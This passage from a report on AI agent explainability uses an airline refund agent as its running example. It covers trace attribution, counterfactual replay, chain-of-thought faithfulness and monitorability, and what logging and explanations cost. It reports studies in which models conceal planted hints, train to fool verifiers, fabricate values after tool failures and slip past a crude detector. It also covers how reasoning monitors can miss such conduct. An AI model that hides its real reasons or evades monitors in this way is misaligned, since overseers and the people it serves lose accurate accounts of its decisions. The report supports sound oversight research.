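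Both sets of scores date from May 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are poor evidence of what current models can do. The scores also depend on the difficulty of the task. Mohammadi's small model caught and correctly located 72% of all inserted faults, but the runs were short and each faulty run contained a single fault that broke a written procedure. Each TRAIL trace contains several errors, some of which may have had little effect on the result.

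People also need to agree on what makes a step responsible. In the refund run, one person might blame the note and another the denial. Zhang and colleagues, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp report, define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. Correcting either the note or the denial would have saved the refund, so the note, the earlier of the two, is responsible under this definition. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that many tools never test the correction and instead estimate its effect from the finished trace.

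### Scoring the steps behind an action

Attribution can be applied to an agent's own history, which Chaduvula and colleagues did not try. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tests this on 1,351 annotated runs. Each run's annotation identifies one action to explain and the earlier part of the run that was its main cause, such as a user's instruction or a tool result.

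They tried two simple methods. "Leave-one-out" removes one earlier part at a time and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the action:

score(part) = L(action | full history) − L(action | history without the part)

L is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens in the action's text. Suppose L for the refund denial is −0.1 with the full history, −1.5 without the note and −0.9 without the refund policy. Removing the note lowers L by 1.4 and removing the policy lowers it by 0.8, so the note ranks first. The other method, incremental attribution, reveals the history one part at a time, in order, and scores each part by how much it raises the action's probability.

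Leave-one-out ranked the annotated cause first in 53.7% of runs and incremental attribution in 36.9%. Neither was better across the board. Incremental attribution did better on actions that carried out the user's task, and leave-one-out did better on harmful actions and on refusals to do something unsafe. Both did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action, as the leave-one-out results show:

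| Action to explain | Cause immediately before the action | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 100% | 12.0% |
| Harmful action | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Safety refusal | 94.6% | 44.6% |

The 100% is not impressive, because in those runs almost nothing preceded the action except the user's instruction.

The refund agent wrote its note just before the denial, so leave-one-out would probably identify it. An engineer could then treat the note as the action to explain and repeat the calculation. A high score for the refund policy would suggest that the agent took the word "basic" from it. This wouldn't be proof, because removing part of the history can leave the model with a conversation unlike any it would receive in use. Leave-one-out can also miss a cause that appears twice. If the agent had written "basic" in two places, removing one would change little, and both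 might score low.

An airline that rents its model may not be able to use either method, because both require the probability of a given text, which suppliers often do not provide. The benchmark's labels are also uncertain. Language models helped write them, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs may have other plausible explanations.

### Rerunning the agent with one change

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is counterfactual replay, in which an engineer restores the agent to an earlier point, changes one thing and runs it again. She should rerun both the original and the changed version many times and compare the results:

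effect of the note = P(denial | original note) − P(denial | corrected note)

If the refund agent denied the refund in 19 of 20 reruns with "basic" in its notes and in 1 of 20 with "flex", the estimated effect would be 90 percentage points.

The reruns with the original note are essential. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if any version leads to success. This rule could count a harmless step as responsible, because an agent that usually succeeds might do so on one of several reruns whatever the correction.

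In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) instead has the agent redo a step under the same conditions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. In the refund example, if the agent usually wrote "flex" when it redid the note, the original mistake was a rare slip. If it wrote "basic" every time, redoing the step would not change the outcome, and the engineer would have to look for the cause earlier in the run. Shah has so far validated the method only on synthetic examples with known causes.

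Replay can reveal causes that nobody could find by reading the trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Depending on the case, models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The airline's engineer could present "fare: basic" as a tool result and see whether the agent became more likely to check the booking. She could also remove every mention of basic fares from the policy and let the agent write the note again. If the error disappeared, that would be good evidence that the policy's wording contributed to it.

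The difficulty is that an agent acts on systems that keep changing. By the time the passenger complains, the airline may have closed her request, resold her seat and revised its policy. The engineer can't safely test the agent on the live booking system either, since a rerun might pay a real refund. She has two main alternatives:

- **Recorded tool results.** The software gives the agent the same answers as in the original run. This works only while the agent makes the same calls. If the corrected agent tries to approve the refund, there is no recorded answer to give it.
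- **A test copy of the systems.** The copy can respond to new calls, but it has to match the state of the real systems at the chosen moment. A corrected note combined with a booking that the airline has already closed is a situation the agent would never have met.

A restored copy of an agent's environment can behave differently from the original even when the copy seems perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed script instead of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the position of the random number generator, and restoring it made every run match. The final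 results were the same throughout, so comparing only those would not have revealed the problem.

Language models add another source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a supplier's servers, and it was unavailable on the one such service they tried. An engineer can still compare rates over many reruns, as in the refund example, if the supplier still offers the same model version.

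One proposal would require anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to support the claim by rerunning the agent, or by using a method that others have validated with reruns. They would also have to report how well unedited reruns match the original. Current practice falls well short. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures, and each found at most three that restored a working state and continued the same agent from it.

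### What is feasible

A standard could require some of these explanations now, others only under certain conditions, and some not at all:

| Explanation | Feasible? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did, in order | Now | The log must include notes the agent writes to its own memory |
| Whether an action broke a written rule or contradicted a tool result | Now, for rules and values that a program can check | Someone must write the rules and decide which values to compare |
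| A plain-language account that cites entries in the trace | With conditions | Needs a check against a reference, and tests on agents that do more than answer questions |
| The step most likely to be responsible | With conditions | Useful as a lead for an investigator, with known error rates on similar runs |
| Scores for the influence of earlier steps | With conditions | Needs the model's probabilities; less reliable when the cause is further back |
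| What change would have altered the action | With conditions | Needs a saved state, a safe copy of outside systems and repeated reruns, including unedited ones |
| An exact rerun with a hosted model and live systems | Not in general | The model's output varies and the systems change |
| What happened inside the model when it made the error | Not from a trace | The trace does not contain the model's internal computation |

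The feasible checks are enough to overturn the refund agent's denial. A program can compare the fare in the note with the fare in the booking, and no one has to establish why they differ. The conditional explanations would mostly help the engineer who has to prevent further errors.

A shared test could settle whether a standard should go further. Its organisers would collect runs from agents that take actions with outside effects, such as bookings and payments. Some runs would contain natural faults, some inserted faults, and some no faults. The organisers would establish the cause of each fault by rerunning the agent with and without the suspected step, and would publish how closely the unedited reruns matched the originals. Competing tools would have to identify the causes from the traces alone.

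If tools from different laboratories identified the confirmed cause in most runs and rarely flagged a clean run, a standard could reasonably require causal explanations based on traces. If they failed even with complete logs, it would make more sense to require companies to keep what an investigator needs for a rerun, including the tool results, the model version and its settings. The organisers could also delete the agent's notes from some traces and measure how much worse the tools performed, which would help drafters decide whether to require logging them.

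## Do an agent's stated reasons match what drove it?

A trace can include an agent's stated reasons, but not the computation inside the model that produced its action. Experiments show that stated reasons often omit something that influenced the model, especially when the influence was simple. Researchers can measure how often this happens over many test cases, but nobody can yet certify that an individual explanation matches what drove the action.

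### Agreement, cause and plausibility

People call an explanation "faithful" when it agrees with the trace, when it reports the real cause, and sometimes when it merely sounds right. The refund agent might give any of the three reasons below. The second assumes that the agent is allowed to make exceptions for basic fares and refused one because of a medical note.

| Stated reason | Agrees with the trace? | Reports the cause? | Sounds right? |
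|---|---|---|---|
| "The fare is basic" | With the agent's note, but not with the booking | Probably | Yes |
| "The request came six weeks after the flight" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The policy mentioned basic fares, so I wrote 'basic'" | Yes | Possibly | No |

The reason about the six weeks is the most dangerous, because anyone who checked it against the trace would find nothing wrong.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness strictly. The stated steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. By this definition, citing the six weeks is unfaithful if the agent would also have refused a request made two days after the flight. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), which has agents audit their own reasoning, focuses instead on whether the available evidence supports each step, which is closer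 to agreement with the trace. A standard that required "faithful explanations" without defining the term might therefore accept the six weeks as the reason even if they didn't affect the decision.

### Planting a cue

The usual test for causal faithfulness gives a model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the model admits to it:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
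3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the cue.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models acknowledge cues planted in multiple-choice questions. The six kinds of cue included a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and what looked like leaked grading code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

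Barez and colleagues describe similar results from other experiments. In one, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another case, a model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Following its written steps would have led to a different answer.

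One likely cause of the mismatch is that a language model processes information along many paths at once but writes out a single line of argument. Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, though they would still use it to communicate with people.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks even without planted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

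### Whether leaving something out makes a reason unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any short account of a large computation has to omit something, and the steps it includes may still have contributed to the result.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to mention the cue in at least 80% of cases. They then applied other tests to the same explanations. In one, they made the model "unlearn" individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For one Llama model, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer. The version published in 2026 extends the work to reasoning models.

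Their other main argument is less convincing. They generated many explanations per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the cued answer, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C counts the ways of choosing k samples. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the result for a Gemma model rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, but the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever the model mentions the cue at all. If every explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 attempts would include a mention about 89% of the time. The passenger gets only one explanation, so the relevant figure for her is 13%. For cues hidden in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts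 barely raised the result.

The distinction between false and incomplete reasons is still useful. An explanation of a refused refund can leave out some influences on the agent, but it must include any that would make the refusal unlawful. A standard could name those factors and require tests for them.

### Simple influences and complex ones

Models seem much more likely to disclose an influence when they have to reason through it in writing. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with maths problems that the models couldn't solve on their own and 131 clues that gave away the answers. The clues varied in difficulty, and one required a model to count the characters in a phrase and add 4,002.

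METR found only three runs, out of 21,272 with clues that required written reasoning, in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. An automated detector that read the reasoning caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The detector worked nearly as well on easy clues that the models didn't acknowledge.

These results are encouraging for anyone trying to catch an agent planning something complicated, but they are less relevant to the refund. Reasoning can meet METR's standard if it shows the steps but misstates where they came from, such as when a model claims that it saw the calculation in a dream. Detection was also easier in these tests than it would be with a one-sentence reason for refusing an exception, because reasoning that reaches the answer to a hard maths problem without solving it looks suspicious.

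Newer models show the same pattern. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a 2026 replication of related work, found that every model it tested followed simple hints without disclosing them. They did so at rates above the no-hint baseline, by 3 percentage points for the best models and 38 for GPT-5.5. They followed complex hints at close to the baseline rate.

A medical note is a simple influence, but it could also act indirectly by making the agent read the grounds for an exception more strictly. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can influence such choices while the written argument remains plausible and hard to fault.

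### Measuring monitorability instead

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a full account of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text. Monitorability is easier, since the tester only has to know whether the model did a particular thing and whether a monitor could tell. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) proposes three kinds of test:

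| Test | What the tester does | What the monitor must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changes the prompt in a way that shifts the model's answers | That the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Sets a problem with only a few known routes to the solution | Which route the model took |
| Outcome property | Sets a task in which the result shows whether the model misbehaved | The misbehaviour, from the reasoning |

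Outcome tests are closest to what an overseer needs, but the result they treat as known can be wrong. One set of tasks requires programs so short that a model should be able to pass only by cheating. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid 93-character program for a task whose 96-character limit was supposed to be impossible to meet.

A monitor also needs reasoning that adds something. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses this with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

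I(Z; O | X) > 0

X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the action. The condition requires the chain of thought to contain information about the action that the prompt does not. Once "fare: basic" is in the refund agent's notes, anyone who knows the policy can predict the denial, so reasoning that repeats the rule adds almost no information. Even when the chain of thought contains such information, a real monitor may miss it.

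OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A test result for one model version should therefore not be applied to the next.

### Tests on agents

Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that make a series of decisions. Six language models played poker against one another and against simple programs. Before each action, the agent wrote a short reason and a structured record of its decision. It also kept numerical profiles of its opponents, covering traits such as aggressiveness.

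A language model then compared each reason with the action, the profiles and facts about the game, such as the estimated chance of winning. A set of fixed rules provided a second check. Both could label a reason "rationalised", meaning that it contained contradictions, was implausible or omitted relevant beliefs:

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the language model | Rationalised, according to the rules |
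|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| After the fourth | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| After the fifth | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The language model also labelled 77% of the reasons given for high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 38% for other actions. If the same were true of other agents, their stated reasons would be least reliable for high-risk actions.

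But these figures mostly measure whether a stated reason is plausible and agrees with the trace. An agent could count as rationalising if it honestly reported a foolish motive, and as faithful if it gave a sensible but false reason. The rules labelled all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, which suggests that they partly penalise risk itself. The two checks also give different overall rates for the problem, 43% and 21%. The models included small ones such as GPT-4.1-mini, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents.

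Wang and colleagues ran a causal test too, but on the agents' beliefs rather than their reasons. They changed one number in an opponent's profile, by enough to turn a score of 0.5 into 0.92 or 0.08, and reran the decision. The action changed in 26% to 27% of cases, and the shifts were in the expected direction 88% to 89% of the time. The recorded beliefs therefore had some influence on what the agents did, but the audit cannot establish that their stated reasons did.

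*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies counterfactual replay to an agent's reasoning by replacing one step with a contradictory one. A tester could change "the request came six weeks after the flight" to "two days after". If the refund agent still refused the exception, the delay probably wasn't decisive. If it granted the exception, that would show only that the delay mattered, and the medical note could have mattered too. Barez and colleagues warn that such edits can distort the result, as can removing part of an agent's history.

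Some false reasons are easier to find. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. A program can catch an invented value by comparing it with the tool results. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response declared the failure. Naming a failure state in one added sentence of the prompt reduced the dishonesty about tenfold. A protocol that required tools to declare their failures would prevent many false reasons without anyone having to test for faithfulness.

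*Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for another visible contradiction, where an agent acknowledges a risk in its reasoning but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. This works only if the model's reasoning is available and states the risk in words that the search detects.

Designers can also make a stated fact cause the decision. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether models' answers followed from an intermediate structure they had produced. When the models passed that structure to a tool instead of working from it themselves, the gap in faithfulness almost disappeared across eight models and four datasets. The refund agent could pass the fare type to a program that applies the policy. "Denied because the recorded fare is basic" would then be true by design, although the record could still be wrong. This is harder to do for decisions that need judgment, because no program contains the rule.

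### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers used in 2025, trace how internal features contribute to an output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed it combining a kind of lookup table with other addition features. Asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the explanation was plausible, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

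Simpler methods can reveal an influence that the text omits. Zaman and Srivastava decoded the intermediate layers of their models into words and looked for places where "professor" or a similar word ranked among the top five, even though the explanation never used it. A laboratory could look for traces of a medical note in the same way. Finding them would show that the model represented the note, but not that the note changed the decision. To test that, the laboratory could replace the relevant internal values with ones from a run without the note and see whether the refusal disappeared.

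All of this requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or equivalent access from the developer, and the airline has neither. Barez and colleagues add that the tools can need a lot of computing power, may not scale to larger models, and can be hard for experts to interpret. Most of the worked examples cover short computations, such as one addition, whereas the influence of a medical note could pass through several steps, tool calls and notes. Work on agents has started with narrow cases. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), for example, is a case study of web agents that hallucinate page elements.

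For now, a standard could use these methods to check the less demanding tests. If a laboratory with access to the weights found that a model had used the note in runs where the cue test detected no influence, the cue test would need improving.

### What a conformance test could certify

A test for the refund agent could build on the comparison of refusal rates with and without a medical note:

1. Fix the model version, instructions and tools.
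2. Make the same comparison for other factors, including some that should matter, such as the fare type.
3. Have a judge who doesn't know which factor is under test record which factors each stated reason cites.
4. Count omissions of factors that mattered and mentions of factors that did not. Otherwise an agent could pass by listing everything in the booking.

Suppose the agent refuses an exception in 20% of runs without a medical note and 50% with one. The share of refusals that the note accounts for is at least

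(0.50 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 60%

If the agent cites the note in only 15% of its refusals, then in at least 45% of refusals the note changed the decision and the explanation omitted it. This is a strong reason to fail the product.

The calculation can't identify which refusals those are, because the agent would have refused some passengers with medical notes anyway, and their explanations may be complete. *Monitoring Monitorability* makes the same point about planted hints, and therefore scores monitors over groups of runs instead of single ones. A certificate could accurately state that the agent omitted a tested factor in fewer than 1% of cases, but it couldn't show that the passenger's own explanation was complete.

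Two laboratories would also have to use the same judge, or judges with known error rates. For example, Claude 3 Opus found significantly less faithful reasoning than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. Many recent models show only a summary of their reasoning, so the laboratories would have to agree on whether to test the summary or the original. The exact factors should stay secret until the test, because Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers could train models to mention hints without making their explanations more faithful.

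An experiment could settle whether such a certificate is worth having despite that risk. Researchers would test many agents on one set of factors, using realistic tasks such as refunds and loan applications. They would then measure how often the same agents omitted from their explanations other factors that their developers had never seen in a test, and check a sample of the results against the models' internals. If agents that did well on the first set also did well on the second, a standard could reasonably require a minimum score. Otherwise, a pass would show only that an agent discloses the factors on the test, and a standard would do better to require the facts and rules behind each decision, which a program can check.

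## What explanation costs in accuracy, speed and money

An explanation that is right only most of the time may still be worth requiring if it adds little expense or delay and does not make the agent much less accurate. These effects depend on what the standard requires. Logging an agent's actions costs little, and asking for a reason at every step adds a few cents and some delay. Changing the model so that people can follow its reasoning can make it less accurate.

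### Using a model that people can understand

The oldest part of this dispute concerns models that score cases, such as loan applications. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests. Many researchers assume that the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow, which she calls a myth.

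One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

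The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin adds that interpretability can improve accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff get each of 130 factors wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

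She accepts that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build. Later work on structured data mostly supports her. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The "interpretability tax" it found was longer training times for the models designed to be sparsest. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a popular black-box method, on two datasets and did slightly worse on a third.

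None of this applies directly to agents. Nobody has written a program based on a short list of rules that can work out what a passenger wants from her email and find the right booking. The airline could still use an ordinary program to apply the refund policy, the last step.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a way to make language models easier to interpret by setting most of their weights to zero during training, so that each part takes input from only a few others. On simple tasks, the circuits behind a behaviour were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Making a model of a given size sparser reduced its capability, but larger sparse models improved on both capability and interpretability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this training needs substantially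 more computing, and keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Leading open models have hundreds of billions of weights, so a standard that required an interpretable model would rule out nearly every agent on sale.

Rudin's milder proposal would suit a standard better. She suggests that organisations introducing a black-box model should have to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The airline would compare its agent's refund decisions with those of a program that reads the fare from the booking.

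### Training a model to show its work

A developer can keep an ordinary language model and train it to write reasoning that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured how this affects accuracy on grade-school maths problems. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained versions.

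The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, and trained in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model, instructed to be helpful, earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The same model, instructed to be sneaky, earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
4. A new verifier trains on examples that include these solutions, and the next round begins.

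By the end of training, people could check the model's helpful solutions as well as its solutions from before training. But the model gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone, a loss researchers call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final scores as 60% with this training and 80% with training for correctness alone.

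The twenty-point loss is large but may be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method scored 22.3%. They suspect that the original method also suffered because the model could not reason before writing its solution. Their models were small and old, and they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

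A rewritten solution also may not show how the solver reached its answer, because Kim and Lee call it faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. That is enough for a maths problem, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but not for a refusal that may have depended on a medical note, because the explanation could leave the note out.

Smaller changes seem to reduce accuracy less. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, which made it more readable. The model did about as well on maths and slightly worse on coding. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that a different set of rewards improved both accuracy and language consistency. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025), rewarding only correct answers made models more accurate but made their reasoning less consistent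 with their answers. Adding a reward for this consistency improved both. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can also make it less informative. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), a model used just enough of the required language to pass a crude detector while relying on English and Chinese.

The text that helps a model most may not be the clearest to people. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared models trained on several kinds of written reasoning. Training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the highest accuracy, but people rated those traces the hardest to follow. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports the same pattern and suggests producing explanations for users separately from the traces.

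OpenAI's researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning useful to a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. The developer then has higher running costs but doesn't lose accuracy.

### Paying for the extra text

Suppose a standard requires an agent to write a 150-token reason before each of 40 steps, and the agent rereads all its earlier reasons at every later step. The extra text is:

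output: 40 × 150 = 6,000 tokens

input: 150 × (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 39) = 150 × 780 = 117,000 tokens

At Claude Sonnet 5.5's September 2026 list price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, writing the explanations costs $0.06 and rereading them costs about $0.23. The cost of rereading also grows faster as the number of steps increases. At 80 steps, writing would cost $0.12 and rereading about $0.95.

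If tool results add 1,000 tokens at each step, rereading them costs $1.56, and the 29 cents for reasons adds a little under a fifth to that. The refund agent needs only six steps, so its reasons would cost about 1.4 cents per request, or $135 a day for 10,000 requests.

Caching could reduce the airline's cost of rereading, because many suppliers charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. At a tenth of the normal price, the rereading in the 40-step example would cost about 2 cents, before any fee for storing the cache. The software could also remove each reason from what the model rereads after saving it to the log, though the agent might make worse decisions without its earlier reasons.

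The delay may matter more to customers. A model that writes 75 tokens per second would take 80 seconds to write the 6,000 extra tokens. That is harmless in an overnight job but irritating to a passenger waiting in a chat window. If a person has to read each reason before the agent acts, paying that person will probably cost far more than the tokens.

Recording what an agent does adds less overhead than having it explain itself, because the model doesn't have to write anything. The tool in *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent from within the operating system, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. It reads the agent's exchanges with the language model and labels the files and network connections that result, which lets an investigator trace a later action back to the exchange that started it. Its average overhead was below 8%. The middleware in *Securing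 and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also checks what an agent carries over from one stage to the next, such as its memory, but its measurements come from controlled runs with inserted faults, not from live work. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes the overhead of its logging framework as "minimal", but a standard would need a figure.

Storage is cheap too. At about four bytes per token, the 6,000 tokens of reasons take up 24 kilobytes. A log that saved the model's full input at every step would store the same reasons repeatedly, adding about 470 kilobytes per run. The trace format in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) avoids this by letting operators record a hash and a short preview of each prompt. As with Sharif's records, someone still has to keep the full text. Even with the repetition, 10,000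 runs would need less than 5 gigabytes, and cloud storage typically costs a few cents per gigabyte a month.

Analysing the records probably costs more than keeping them. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a single model call as too small a unit for observing agents and a full trajectory as an expensive one. In its example, a stale memory record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18, so an operator can't safely save money by keeping only the last few steps.

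### When explanation improves performance

Kirchner and colleagues note that prompting a language model to write out its steps makes it more accurate, so a developer might pay for much of this text even if no standard required it. A short justification written after the model has decided does not make that decision more accurate.

Traces also help engineers find faults. In the system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), for example, the traces show which of five agents is slow and which call produced a wrong answer.

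Software can use the same records automatically. In examples from *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a failed tool call prompts the agent to save a note about the failure, and repeated failures mark one of its skills for revision. If the airline's engineers found from the traces that the refund agent often miscopied fares, fixing that fault could easily save more money, through fewer wrongful refusals and appeals, than the logging cost.

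### Reasoning without text

Requiring text can also prevent developers from using faster designs. A language model works internally with lists of numbers called vectors, and turning these into words takes time. Some experimental systems let agents reason in vectors, or pass each other their KV caches, which store internal values a model has already computed.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of 18 such methods, cites reports that agents replied 2 to 24 times faster than with text and generated a quarter to a third as many tokens. According to the survey, the speed figures come from different hardware and aren't directly comparable, and publication bias may have inflated the reported accuracy. The speed advantage grows with the length of the text that the receiving agent would otherwise have to read.

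A comparison in *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) found a smaller gain. Agents built on a small Qwen model worked together on 65 problems, exchanging either text or full KV caches:

| | Text | Caches |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| Score with partial credit (F1) | 0.369 | 0.486 |
| Estimated time per problem | 3.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Cache data transferred | None | 279 MB |

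The difference in exact answers is seven of 65 problems, so the true gain could be much smaller. The speed advantage also depends on where the agents run. Sending 279 MB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 seconds, more than three times the time the caches saved.

How much a reader loses depends on the design. In *KVCOMM* (2025), agents reuse caches of text they share, which made reading input about 6.7 times faster with three agents. The text still exists, so an operator can log it. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one agent plans, a second criticises the plan, a third revises it, and only the fourth, which answers, writes any text. If the airline used this design, the mistaken "fare: basic" might never appear in words. A log would still show the booking lookup and the denial, but a program could no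 longer find the error by comparing the note with the booking.

As with chains of thought, a protocol for messages between companies would do little to prevent this. The four agents in that system all run on the same model, and agents inside one company are much more likely to share a model than those of an airline and its partners.

### Which requirements cost the most

The costs fall very unevenly on the different requirements:

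| Requirement | Effect on accuracy | Time and money | Designs ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log of actions | None directly | Some overhead and storage | None |
| A stated reason before each action | Uncertain; may help | About 29 cents for 40 steps in the example, plus the delay | None |
| A readable chain of thought | Possible loss, of disputed size | More computing if a smaller model reasons for longer | Reasoning in vectors |
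| An explanation for the person affected | None if written after the decision | One short text per significant decision | None |
| An interpretable model | Little on structured data; a loss in language models so far | Expertise and extra training | Nearly all current agents |

The two uncertain effects on accuracy need different experiments. Researchers could measure the effect of stated reasons by running one agent on the same realistic tasks with logging alone, with a reason before each action, and with the same amount of extra reasoning in any form. Comparing the last two versions would show whether any improvement came from explaining or just from more reasoning. If the agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, they would need about 700 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 85%, and about 15,000 to detect a fall to 89%.

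To measure how readable reasoning affects performance, researchers would have to train two copies of a current model with the same budget, rewarding only one for readability. They would then compare the copies' accuracy on agent tasks, check whether people could find errors in the reasoning, and test whether it disclosed planted influences. If the readable copy was as accurate as the other and disclosed at least as much, developers would have little reason to resist a readability requirement on grounds of performance. A loss close to the 20 points in the maths experiment would count heavily against the requirement.

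## What explanation costs in privacy and secrecy

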